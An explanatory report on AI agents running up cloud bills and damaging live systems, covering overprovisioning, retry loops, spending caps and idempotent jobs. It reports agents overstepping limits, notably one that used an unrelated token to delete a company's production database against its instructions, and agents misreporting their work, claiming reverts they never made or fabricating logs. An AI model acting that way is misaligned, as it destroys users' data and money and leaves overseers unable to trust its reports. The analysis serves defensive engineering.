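Customers pay for reserved cloud capacity whether or not they use it. Santoski (2026), in *Dramatic cost increase for SQL Azure DB*, complained that costs had risen 60% in a month even though the database had shrunk from 380 to 204 GB and was little used. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the price depends mainly on the computing power reserved, the maximum size configured and the backups.

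Al Hasan and Biswas found only two cases of overprovisioning among 547 confirmed failures, which they collected from public issue reports about coding tools. This is weak evidence that overprovisioning is rare, because people report failures they notice, and an oversized database still works well. The researchers also warn that a collection of failures can't show how often agents fail.

The best-known case of 2026 involved both oversized machines and repeated deployments. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet. In May, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to index the network by a deadline. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the episode from the network's side. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026),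 the agent decided that it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and Lambda functions. It then applied its template, a file describing all these resources, repeatedly, which created duplicates. About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

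The amount may be unreliable because both the bill and the explanation for it are the operator's own reports, as Kelly points out in writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents. The email announcing the bill also asked for cryptocurrency donations. The explanation is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it.

### Fan-out

Fan-out means that one trigger starts many jobs at once, which makes pipelines useful because nobody has to start each job by hand. The November refresh starts 30 daily runs, and each of those starts about 3,333 runs for individual files, or about 100,000 file runs in total. If every file run also started two more jobs, say one to check the totals and one to update a regional report, that would add about 200,000 jobs. A wrong date in the original trigger therefore multiplies the number of jobs at every later step.

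Published cases in which a model set off thousands of function runs this way are hard to find. In the closest case, reserved database capacity multiplied instead. *AI School Fees* (Khan, 2026) reconstructs it from the project's code history. Khan, an engineer turned manager, was building an internal application on Azure and had written in several project documents that the database must stay within the free allowance of 1,000 request units per second, Azure's measure of database capacity. Khan wanted about ten containers (roughly like tables) to share 400 units.

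The agent wrote a setup script that put the setting `--throughput 400` on the command that creates a container instead of the one that creates the database, so each container got its own 400 units. The script also created a second database for development, with ten more containers. The total was 2 × 10 × 400 = 8,000 units, eight times the free allowance. Khan audited the damage about two weeks later and moved everything to shared capacity.

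In March, while working on an unrelated feature, the agent restored the code that could create a paid development database, as part of a commit that added 3,425 lines. By the post's own figures, this second episode created only a risk of extra capacity, although Khan's title says the agent burned through the budget twice. Khan then made the program stop with an error if anyone tried to use a cloud database for development.

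The wrong setting was valid, and the command worked. Someone who knew Azure's database well could have caught the mistake by reading the script. A non-expert would first have noticed it on the bill, even though the instruction to keep costs at zero was very clear.

### Retry loops

Retries exist for good reasons. A network connection drops, a service is briefly busy, and a second attempt works. If one attempt in a hundred fails for such a reason, allowing three retries raises the cost of the November job from $200 to about $202. The expensive case is a permanent fault that affects every file, such as a renamed column. Then all 100,000 files use all four attempts, and the company pays $800 for a job that produces nothing. (If the fault appears in the first second, the cost is far lower.)

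Retries at different levels multiply, even when each setting looks moderate to the engineer who chose it. Suppose the function platform retries each failed run three times, and the pipeline scheduler does the same with each failed task. That allows 4 × 4 = 16 attempts per file. If the assistant sees an error and submits the whole job three more times, there can be 64 attempts per file, and the November refresh costs about $12,800.

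A model can also accidentally get around a retry limit. The scheduler counts repeats of one job, so if the model changes a parameter and submits a new job, the count restarts at zero. Functions can also loop without a model. If a function runs whenever a file arrives in a folder and saves its output to the same folder, each run triggers another.

The most expensive documented loop involved an accounting agent at a global financial-services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. While reconciling anomalies in a ledger, the agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called for that record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction and made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions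 because it could write to the company's billing databases.

That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. One call cost over a thousand times as much as one file in the sales example. Churchill doesn't say which services the agent was calling, so some or all of the money may have gone to model fees billed through a cloud account. No attacker was involved. A data engineer reconciling the ledger by hand would presumably have given up on the record after a few attempts.

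### Forgotten resources

A database or virtual machine keeps costing money until someone deletes it. A failed job can add to the bill by leaving behind the parts it had already created. Hsu describes a test system whose deployment failed partway. Nobody removed the parts that had already started, which would have cost about $400 in a month. An automatic alarm drew attention to them when they had cost about $29.

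The same thing happens without agents. In the online thread *Tell me your surprise AWS bill story*, Berry recalls a previous employer that left some large graphics processors running and spent $80,000 in two weeks, or nearly $240 an hour. Another contributor, Mike Young, paid $50 a month for almost two years for a side project that was supposedly shut off. The cloud account was tied to a dead email address, so Young couldn't log in and eventually cancelled the credit card. These are anecdotes, but they involve people who were already familiar with cloud accounts.

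The risk of leaving a machine running unnoticed is probably greater with a chat assistant. An engineer who starts a machine at least knows that it exists. But if a sales manager asks for a forecast and the assistant starts a machine to calculate it, the manager gets the forecast, closes the window and has no reason to think anything is still running.

### Cloud charges and model fees

Someone who starts a job through an assistant can pay for both the model and the cloud resources, and reports about expensive agents often mix the two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on the model Claude for coding tasks and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. This is by far the largest sum in any of these cases, and it shows that even a company that sells cloud computing can overlook a large AI bill.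 But the money went to model fees, so the case doesn't show what happens when an assistant starts a pipeline.

| Case | Who was using the agent | What the money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure database | A developer | Cloud resources | $2,400 |
| DN42 scan | Someone of unknown background | Cloud resources | $6,531, later $1,894 |
| Azure containers | An engineer turned manager | Cloud resources | Not stated |
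| Ledger agent | A financial-services company | Paid calls to unnamed services | About $50,000 |
| Amazon's coding project | Amazon | Model fees | $1.8 million |

None of these cases clearly involves a non-expert. The closest is the DN42 operator, who gave an agent full access and, according to InfoQ, concluded afterwards that "next time a better agent is needed". The sums therefore don't show what a sales manager's mistakes would cost. But the causes don't depend on the user being a developer, and these developers had a better chance of noticing them than a non-expert would.

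### Why nobody sees the price in time

The definition of `run_backfill` contains no price, and neither does the reply from Google's `trigger_dag`. Lambda's rates may well be in a model's training data, but calculating the bill also requires the number of files, how long each one takes, how many fail and what else each run starts. The model could look up some of this. In the Azure case, the agent chose a database without checking the size of the data, although it could have done so.

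Khan suspects that the agent copied the pattern it had seen most often in Azure's documentation. If so, a general instruction to save money won't reliably help, because the agent also has to recognise which settings cost money.

The manager sees even less. If the chat window shows a dollar figure, it may not include the cloud job. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code calculates a session's cost from the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at standard list rates. A figure like that could correctly show 40 cents for a conversation that had just started a $9,601 job. Kelly notes the same gap in the tools that companies use to limit spending on models, which count calls to the model but not new virtual machines.

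The cloud provider records the charges after a delay, which InfoQ puts at up to 24 hours for AWS. The November job finishes in 100 minutes, so the manager could start it after lunch, misread the result, run it twice more before going home and see no cost for any of the three runs until the next day.

A cost estimate would help, though it can be wrong. Hsu's deployment had one, but it used the basic rate when the actual rate was six times higher. For the sales refresh, the engineers could have `run_backfill` count the files and process a sample before the rest. Processing a hundred files costs about 20 cents and shows how long each file takes and how many attempts it needs. The function could then multiply the cost per file by 1,200,000 instead of 100,000, and the confirmation form would show about $2,400 where the manager expected $200. The sample would miss charges from later jobs that it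 didn't start, and it can't be used to estimate the cost of a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run.

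## Spending limits and how quickly they act

A loop has no natural end, so a company needs something that stops a job once it has spent too much. Stopping takes time, and the job keeps spending in the meantime:

```
loss before a stop = spending rate × (metering delay + time for the stop to take effect)
```

The metering delay is the time a charge takes to appear in the figures the limit relies on. Stopping the spending then takes more time, for example to switch off a trigger.

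Suppose the November refresh is running at full speed, with 1,000 copies of `run_backfill` running at once, each using 2 GB of memory. At AWS's list price, that costs 1,000 × 2 × $0.0000166667 = $0.033 a second, or $2 a minute. After reaching its limit, the company spends another $2 if the two delays add up to one minute, or $960 if they add up to eight hours. The table also shows the cost if each one-minute run causes a charge elsewhere, such as the one-cent address lookup or the 10 GB warehouse query.

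| What is running | Cost per minute | Loss with a one-minute delay | Loss with an eight-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions alone | $2 | $2 | $960 |
| Functions and address lookups | $12 | $12 | $5,760 |
| Functions and warehouse queries | $52 | $52 | $24,960 |

The company pays for whatever the job spends during the delay, on top of the limit. If the model misreads the request and refreshes twelve months instead of one, the functions alone run for 20 hours and cost $2,400. They reach a $40 limit after 20 minutes. With a one-minute delay the job stops at $42, and with an eight-hour delay it stops at $1,000. The ordinary November job takes 100 minutes, so it finishes before a limit with an eight-hour delay can stop it.

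AWS Budgets, AWS's standard tool for comparing spending with a target, updates its data up to three times a day, according to Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*. A delay of eight hours is therefore realistic. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take more than 24 hours. Because of these delays, the most useful controls are often those that don't rely on billing data.

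### Estimates and limits on size

A cost estimate or dry run comes before the job costs anything. It can catch the twelve-month mistake, but not if the manager ignores the estimate. Some services can calculate part of the estimate exactly. For example, Google's data warehouse BigQuery can report how much data a query would read without running it.

With a limit on query size, the warehouse refuses any query that would read more than, say, 20 GB, so nobody has to read a number. This stops a single enormous query, but it would allow all 100,000 of the 10 GB queries in the example, which together cost $5,000. With a daily quota of 50,000 GB, the warehouse would refuse further queries after the first 5,000, which would cost $250.

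BigQuery has daily quotas for a whole project and for each user (Pawa IT, *Google Cloud Update July '25*, 2025). The per-user quota works as intended only if the job runs with the manager's own credentials. If everyone's jobs run as `assistant-pipelines`, the warehouse counts the whole staff as one user, and one person's mistake can use up everyone's quota.

A limit on run time stops functions that hang. AWS lets a Lambda function run for up to 15 minutes. If all 100,000 runs hung for that long, the November job would cost $3,000 instead of $200. A 90-second limit would keep the cost to $300. But a time limit on each run does not stop a job from starting too many normal runs.

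Limiting how many copies of a function run at once lowers the spending rate, so less money is spent before a later control acts. With 100 copies instead of 1,000, the functions cost 20 cents a minute, and an eight-hour delay costs $96 instead of $960. The total cost of a finished job stays the same, but the November refresh takes nearly 17 hours instead of 100 minutes, so a manager who starts it after lunch gets the figures the next morning. That may be acceptable for a monthly report but not for a customer waiting on a web page, so the limit should apply only to jobs that the assistant starts.

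### Loop detection

Loop detection is triggered by repetition rather than cost. Lambda, for example, normally stops a function after it has triggered itself about 16 times through certain AWS storage, queue and messaging services. At a fifth of a cent per run, such a loop costs about three cents before it is stopped. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through any other service.

The host can also watch for loops in the model's tool calls. A rule that stopped the accounting agent after five failures on the same record would have cut the loss from $50,000 to about $17. A rule that looks for identical calls is easier to write, but like a retry limit, it stops working if the model changes a parameter. Strict rules also block useful work, because 100,000 runs of the same function can be a fault or a normal November workload.

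### Reserving the money before each call

The best collection of documented overruns covers fees for agents' use of language models. *Token Budgets* (Sajjad Khan, June 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 21 software projects for building or running agents. All come from public GitHub reports, filed mostly by developers. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code.

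The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently written software, but Khan warns that it doesn't measure how common they are. Khan chose projects that had spending controls or complaints about costs, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for a budget feature that didn't exist. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of all 110 entries, though two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

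Khan's remedy is to reserve money before each call:

1. The software estimates the most that the next call could cost.
2. It subtracts that amount from the remaining budget. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call.
3. After the call, it replaces the estimate with the actual charge and returns the difference to the budget.

The reservation method removes the metering delay because the software sets money aside before the model provider charges anything. Khan compared it with five existing tools on a task that kept retrying, with a two-cent budget. All five tools overspent in all 30 runs, and the reservation method never did. Some of the tools limited the number of steps, which does little to control cost when one step can be much longer than another. Others checked the cost after each call, so they allowed one call too many.

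Reservation can still fail when several agents share a budget. Khan tested a main agent that gave work to three sub-agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was 60 thousandths of a cent, and each call actually cost 23. Without synchronisation, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost. Each check passed, so together the sub-agents spent 69 thousandths of a cent. This happened in all 30 runs.

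A lock fixes this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check and change the balance. The first sub-agent reserved 31, which left 29, and the software refused the other two. Properly locked counters overspent in none of 30 runs, whether Khan wrote them in Python or Rust. Khan also tried giving each sub-agent its own share of the budget. Each call had to reserve 31, so no sub-agent could start with a share of 20. When Khan raised the total budget to 100, all three ran and spent a combined 69.

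These runs were almost identical because Khan had set the model to respond as predictably as possible. The result of 30 against zero demonstrates how the fault works but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. Khan's own Rust library goes further than a lock, because a program that tries to use the same budget twice won't compile. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

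The method is deliberately cautious. With Khan's default estimates, it reserved four to six times what calls cost, so it can refuse a call that the budget would have covered. A more accurate estimate added roughly one to two seconds to each call. The guarantee also fails for reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. Providers charge for that working, but the usual limit on answer length doesn't always apply to it.

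Like Khan's experiments, the newest product of this kind concerns model fees. At its conference on 1 December, AWS presented Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget for models. Goldstuck (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model. Like other limits on model spending, it would not affect a backfill already started during the conversation.

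The same method should work for functions, though, because memory and the time limit together set the maximum charge for a run. With 2 GB and a 90-second limit, that maximum is 0.3 cents. `run_backfill` could subtract this from a $40 budget before it starts each file and return 0.1 cents if the file takes a minute. The job would stop at or before $40 without waiting for a bill. All the copies would need to share one locked counter, or they would repeat the sub-agents' mistake. The company would also have to reserve money for lookups and warehouse queries, which the function's limits don't cover.

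AWS checks spending in advance in at least one service, its quantum computing service Braket. According to AWS, a customer sets a spending limit for a particular quantum computer, and Braket checks each new task against it. However, the limit doesn't cover simulators or the ordinary computers used alongside the quantum computer.

### Alerts

An alert sends a message but leaves the job running, so its delay includes the time until somebody reads the message, identifies the job and finds out how to stop it. Google's spending alerts go out at 50%, 80% and 100% of the target. If the functions are spending $2 a minute against a $40 target, the first and last thresholds are ten minutes apart. Google emails the alerts to billing administrators and project owners, who may not know about the sales manager's refresh.

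Faster detection helps a little. In July, Google added warnings that use early signals to flag unusual daily costs, instead of waiting for the final figures (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). The warnings cover only four services, including Cloud Run functions. They list the three items that contributed most to the increase, so the recipient of the email has less searching to do.

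Alerts work best for slow losses and are almost useless against an agent that spends $50,000 in an hour. A forgotten search machine that costs $136 a month wastes less than $5 a day, so it hardly matters whether someone reads the alert email at midnight or at nine the next morning.

### Hard caps at AWS and Google Cloud

A hard cap stops the service when spending reaches the limit. Both AWS and Google Cloud introduced one in 2026, with quite different coverage.

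| | AWS project spend limits | Google Cloud Spend Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 September 2026 | 28 July 2026, as a public preview |
| Who can use it | A limited number of customers, on a paid plan | Direct customers, but not those who buy through a reseller |
| What it covers | A whole project, by the month | One service in one project, by the month |
| Delay | AWS's guide gives no figure | "Within minutes" for AI services; Google gives no figure for Cloud Run |
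| Running services | AWS stops all of the project's resources | Requests in progress finish, and Google blocks new ones |
| Stored data | AWS keeps it, but deletes it if the customer does nothing for 90 days | Google keeps it and continues to charge for storage |
| Restarting | The customer raises the limit and may have to restart some resources by hand | Automatic at the start of the next month, or earlier by hand |

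AWS's *Sign up for Amazon (new)* explains that the AWS limit is part of a new way of signing up, in which a project contains an AWS account and its sharing settings. This is why Convective could still write on 4 December that AWS doesn't sell a hard limit for an account. That is probably still true in practice for most existing customers. They can install a free AWS program that shuts down some resources when spending nears a limit they choose. AWS's list of supported resources includes virtual machines and several kinds of database and analysis service, but not Lambda, and AWS says that storage and networking may continue to cost money.

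AWS describes its new limit as the most a customer will pay in a month. The customer can't set it below $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. A company whose sales project normally costs $3,000 a month therefore can't use it to cap one refresh at $40.

Customers can also switch on controls that act before the limit. According to AWS, these block new resources about seven days before the project is forecast to reach its limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive resources about four days before. These controls suit costs that build up slowly, but they are too slow for a job that spends its whole budget in 20 minutes.

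Some of these "pauses" delete resources. AWS pauses an expensive virtual machine by saving a copy of its disks and then deleting the machine. If the main cost is reserved capacity for a model the customer has trained, AWS deletes the model, and the customer has to train it again. For Lambda, AWS disables the triggers but leaves the function in place. It is unclear from AWS's description whether this also blocks a connector that calls the function directly, so a company should test that before relying on it.

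Google's cap covers Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions and two AI services, but not BigQuery or managed Airflow. If functions on Google's cloud ran up charges at the rates in the example and the company capped them at $40, they would reach the cap after 20 minutes. By then, the warehouse queries would have cost another $1,000.

The delay for functions is also hard to predict, because Google uses fast estimates for some services and slower actual costs for the rest, and doesn't say which it uses for Cloud Run functions. The customer pays for anything beyond the cap, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit. That margin is enough if the delay is a few minutes, but over a 24-hour delay the functions in the example could spend another $2,880.

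Google's July announcement said that a block would stay in place until someone lifted it, but the current documentation says that it ends automatically when the next month begins. If a faulty schedule caused the overspending and nobody has fixed it, the spending can start again on the first of the month. If someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless somebody also raises the amount.

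### Whether caps should be the default

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) argues that every pay-by-use service should have a hard spending cap by default. Agents make it much easier to start things that cost money, and a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep. Customers who want no cap could tick a prominent box accepting responsibility for the charges.

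The main objection to a spending cap is that it can take down a working service. An online shop might reach its limit on a busy day and show errors to customers trying to pay. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is plausible for a hobby project or a small company, but Willison offers no evidence, and a large shop could lose more than $10,000 in an hour of errors.

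Some customers don't want a cap chosen for them. When Google announced that spending caps for its Gemini models would start in April 2026, a developer called Donald asked on Google's forum why the company couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". AWS says its own limits are designed for experiments and learning, and suit live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable. Nambi suggests starting with limits in test and development environments.

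A cap can also stop a job partway through. At $2 a minute, a $40 cap would end the November refresh after about 20,000 files, or six days of data. If the job writes its results as it goes, the dashboard will show new data for six days and old data for the other 24, and the sales manager may not notice.

Capping only the assistant's jobs would resolve much of the disagreement. The sales manager's company could run those jobs in a separate project with a hard cap and leave the online shop's project uncapped. The cap would then stop a runaway backfill without closing the shop. The company's own software would still have to limit spending on each job, because both providers' caps apply to monthly spending.

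A default cap seems clearly right for someone working alone, because a person who can't judge the cost of a job is also unlikely to look for a setting that limits it. Willison's tick box would protect that person until the cap first interrupted their work, since ticking the box would then be the quickest way to get the work running again.

### What an automatic stop should measure

An automatic stop can't work reliably if the billing figures it uses are wrong. On 16 July 2026, a configuration change at AWS corrupted the data that its billing system uses to convert units. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* reports that customers who normally paid tens of dollars a month saw estimates of billions or more. Amazon said the estimates didn't reflect actual usage or charges, according to Shanklin's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (2026).

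AWS's own alarms detected the problem within eight minutes, but they didn't halt the billing process or alert engineers. AWS began to investigate about four and a half hours later, after customers complained, and false estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours (Heaton, 2026, *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it*, citing AWS's status update). AWS has since changed the alarms to halt the process and alert engineers.

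The false figures also set off customers' own budget and anomaly alerts, according to an AWS statement in The Stack's *AWS admits bill error alarms failed to rouse engineering*. One user panicked and "destroyed everything on this account", according to The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*.

These accounts describe false alerts and one person's reaction, not automatic shutdowns. It is fairly safe to infer that an automatic stop triggered by those estimates would have shut down healthy systems. Some companies may well have such a stop, since Convective recommends an automatic block as part of a home-made spending cap.

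The first stop would probably be safer if it relied on usage that the company can count itself, such as the number of runs, their duration and the amount of data they read. The company's software can multiply these counts by known prices within seconds. The company can also use the counts to check the bill. A thousand copies of `run_backfill` can't cost more than about $89,000 in a month, even if they never stop, so an estimate of a billion dollars for that function must be wrong. In that case, the software should call an engineer instead of shutting anything down.

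Counting usage misses any service that nobody thought to count and becomes inaccurate when prices change, so the provider's cap is still worth having as a slower backup. Because either figure can be wrong, the automatic response should be easy to reverse. It can block new runs and leave the deletion of machines, models or data to someone who has checked the figures.

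## Changes to live systems and whether they can be undone

When a spending cap stops the November refresh partway, the charges end but the dashboard is left partly updated. According to the sales manager's confirmation form, the changes to the figures could be undone until 18 December, but that is true only if an engineer arranged to keep the old figures until then.

### What makes an action hard to undo

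| What the job did | What it takes to undo it | What stays wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted November's sales data | A copy, or the shops' original files to recompute it from | Anything people couldn't do while the data was missing |
| Overwrote the figures | A copy of the old figures | Decisions that people based on the wrong ones |
| Emailed a report to six regional offices | Nothing can recall it | The offices have read it |
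| Changed an exchange rate that every pipeline uses | The old rate, and a re-run of every job that used the new one | Any emails or orders those jobs sent |

Recomputing can restore only data that software derived from other data. If an accountant corrected twelve entries in `sales_daily` by hand, a refresh erases those corrections, and recomputing can't restore them because they aren't in the shops' files.

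Overwriting data is often worse than deleting it because it is harder to notice. Users report an empty dashboard within the hour, but a plausible wrong total can go unnoticed for weeks. By then the saved copy of the old data may have expired, and other jobs may have used the wrong total.

A mistake in a shared setting also spreads to the jobs that use it. After a mistaken change to an exchange rate, an engineer can restore the old value in seconds, but then has to find out which jobs ran in the meantime. In UnderSpecBench, agents overstepped most often on shared control systems of this kind.

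### Retries and half-finished jobs

A job can also corrupt data even when the request is correct and the model understands it. Suppose the shops' sales for 1 November come to $50,000, and `run_backfill` adds each file's amount to that day's total. The engineers provided `delete_partition` because a refresh without it would count the same sales twice and record $100,000.

The assistant deletes the day's sales data and starts the job, which fails after adding $30,000 in sales. The scheduler retries from the beginning and adds the full $50,000, for a total of $80,000. The retry succeeds, so the log shows no remaining error, but the dashboard overstates the day's sales by 60%.

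An idempotent job gives the same result whether it runs once or several times. In mathematical notation, f(f(x)) = f(x). The usual way to get there is to replace a result instead of adding to it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM sales_daily WHERE day = '2026-11-01';
INSERT INTO sales_daily (day, shop, total)
  SELECT day, shop, SUM(amount)
  FROM shop_files
  WHERE day = '2026-11-01'
  GROUP BY day, shop;
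COMMIT;
```

`BEGIN` and `COMMIT` mark a transaction, so the database applies both changes or neither. If the job crashes halfway, the old figures are still there. If it runs five times, the total is $50,000 each time. The file-by-file runs can also be repeated without changing the total if each one stores its amount under the file's name, because a retry then replaces the entry instead of adding another.

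This design also lets the company bar the assistant from calling `delete_partition`, because a refresh no longer needs it. One function deletes and recomputes the data inside a transaction. If these were two separate tool calls, anything that stopped the assistant between them would leave data missing.

Each day's data is now either all old or all new, but the month can still contain both. To prevent that, the function can write all 30 days to a new table and switch the dashboard over after finishing the last day. A job that hits its spending cap partway through then leaves the dashboard unchanged.

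To avoid sending an email twice, the job can give each one a key, such as `sales-2026-11-north`, and check a list of sent keys before sending. A small risk of duplicates remains because the job may crash after sending an email but before recording its key. An email service that accepts these keys and discards duplicates can remove that risk.

Google's hint marks `trigger_dag` as not safe to repeat because that depends on how somebody wrote the pipeline behind it, which a connector can't detect. Idempotence only protects against repetition, so an idempotent job that recomputes `revenue_booked` by mistake will produce the same unwanted result every time.

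### What 547 reported failures show

Al Hasan and Biswas, whose collection includes the $2,400 Azure bill, also recorded how much damage each failure did. They started with 16,586 public GitHub problem reports about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on each report, which cut the number to 789. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm, leaving 547.

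The researchers rated 326 of these failures high or critical. "High" (176 cases) means severe damage that someone could repair with a lot of manual work. "Critical" (150 cases) means immediate and irreversible harm, including money already spent. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48. Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for over 65% of the failures. Setup is more like starting cloud jobs than bug fixing is, and 68.4% of the setup failures were high or critical.

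Many reports also describe an agent that gave a false account of its work. The researchers applied three labels for this:

- **Deception** (86 cases): the agent stated that it had done something, without evidence that it had.
- **Fabrication** (53): the agent produced fake evidence, such as an invented log.
- **False assurance** (50): the agent presented flawed or unchecked work as sound.

These add up to 189, but one report can have several labels, so the number of separate incidents is between 86 and 189. The labels describe only the text the agents produced, not their intent.

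In one of these cases, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the change, but it had not. The developer could check this by looking at the file, but the sales manager, told that "the old figures are back", has only the dashboard to go by and may not remember the old figures. Confirmation that an undo has worked should therefore come from the database.

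The 547 reported failures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The rate would be about one in 1,800 if they came from one million sessions, and one in 183,000 if they came from a hundred million. Both figures assume that users reported every failure, which they certainly didn't.

The 60% share of severe cases has the same weakness. If users reported one in ten severe failures but only one in a hundred mild ones, severe failures could be just 13% of all failures and still make up 60% of the reports. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the total is missing and that the reports are skewed towards severe cases. But in some of their numbered findings they claim more than such data can support, for instance that catastrophic risk "scales directly" with an agent's freedom to act.

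Developers filed these reports, mostly in 2025 and largely about Claude Code, so they predate current models. A non-expert whose assistant overwrote a table might never find out, and would be unlikely to file a report on GitHub.

Controlled tests include the runs that go well. InfraBench, a test of agents on infrastructure tasks, found few destructive actions in 515 logged trials, although unflagged runs may also have caused damage. In Azure tasks set by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Such deletions seem uncommon per task, but a company makes many requests. If one request in 500 destroyed something, a staff making 100 requests a day would lose something once a working week on average.

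### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and customer records of car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, gives one account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data.

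On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is roughly a hard disk in the cloud. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume, which held the live data. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

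Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands. The request contained a string of letters and digits instead of the word "production", which a person would have wanted to see.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Crane says every Railway token has full powers and customers can't restrict them. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

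The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wanted limits by operation as well as by project and environment, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit only where a token works. A project token for managing the live site's domains might well have been able to delete the live volume too.

Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, whereas someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway already knew about this difference. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer used the same call on 13 April, eleven days earlier, to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person may have made the same mistake by hand.

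Crane found that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

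More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on 27 April, according to a post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirm the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as data centre failures. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. It isn't clear why Railway's staff took days to establish this, or whether they would have looked as hard for a customer whose post hadn't drawn millions of views.

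Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be what happened, but a model produces such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, so it isn't a record of what led to the command. The token, the request and the missing delay are much firmer evidence.

The agent at PocketOS, a software company, had a command line and could search files. A sales manager's assistant with two tools couldn't have found that token. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's own connector, which offers agents a fixed set of tools, but goes too far in concluding that it's "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there, since a fixed tool can still be destructive, as `delete_partition` is.

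### The television series

In October 2026, a case that seemed to involve people outside the software industry made international news. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an agent.

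According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can assemble the series again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

The claim about the agent therefore rests on unnamed sources in one newspaper, and the only party known to have investigated rejects it. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but it is hard to see why blaming human error on its own side would make it look better. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* names the agent in its headline but notes that nobody had reported what the agent was doing on the server. The case shouldn't count as a deletion by AI, but it does show how much work can be lost when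 a backup fails, whether a person or an agent deletes the files.

Well-documented cases of a non-technical user's assistant destroying live cloud data are hard to find. Crane mentions someone who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, but gives no details, and the files were apparently on a personal computer. Such cases may be scarce because few non-experts have assistants with this much access yet, or because they don't publish what goes wrong.

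### Separate test environments

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, but the separation failed because the agent could access a token that also worked in production. If production had accepted only credentials stored where the agent could not access them, the same wrong guess would have produced an error message.

`delete_partition` has a similar flaw because it lacks a field for the environment. The company could give the assistant two connectors with separate identities, one for each environment, and allow the live connector only to replace figures.

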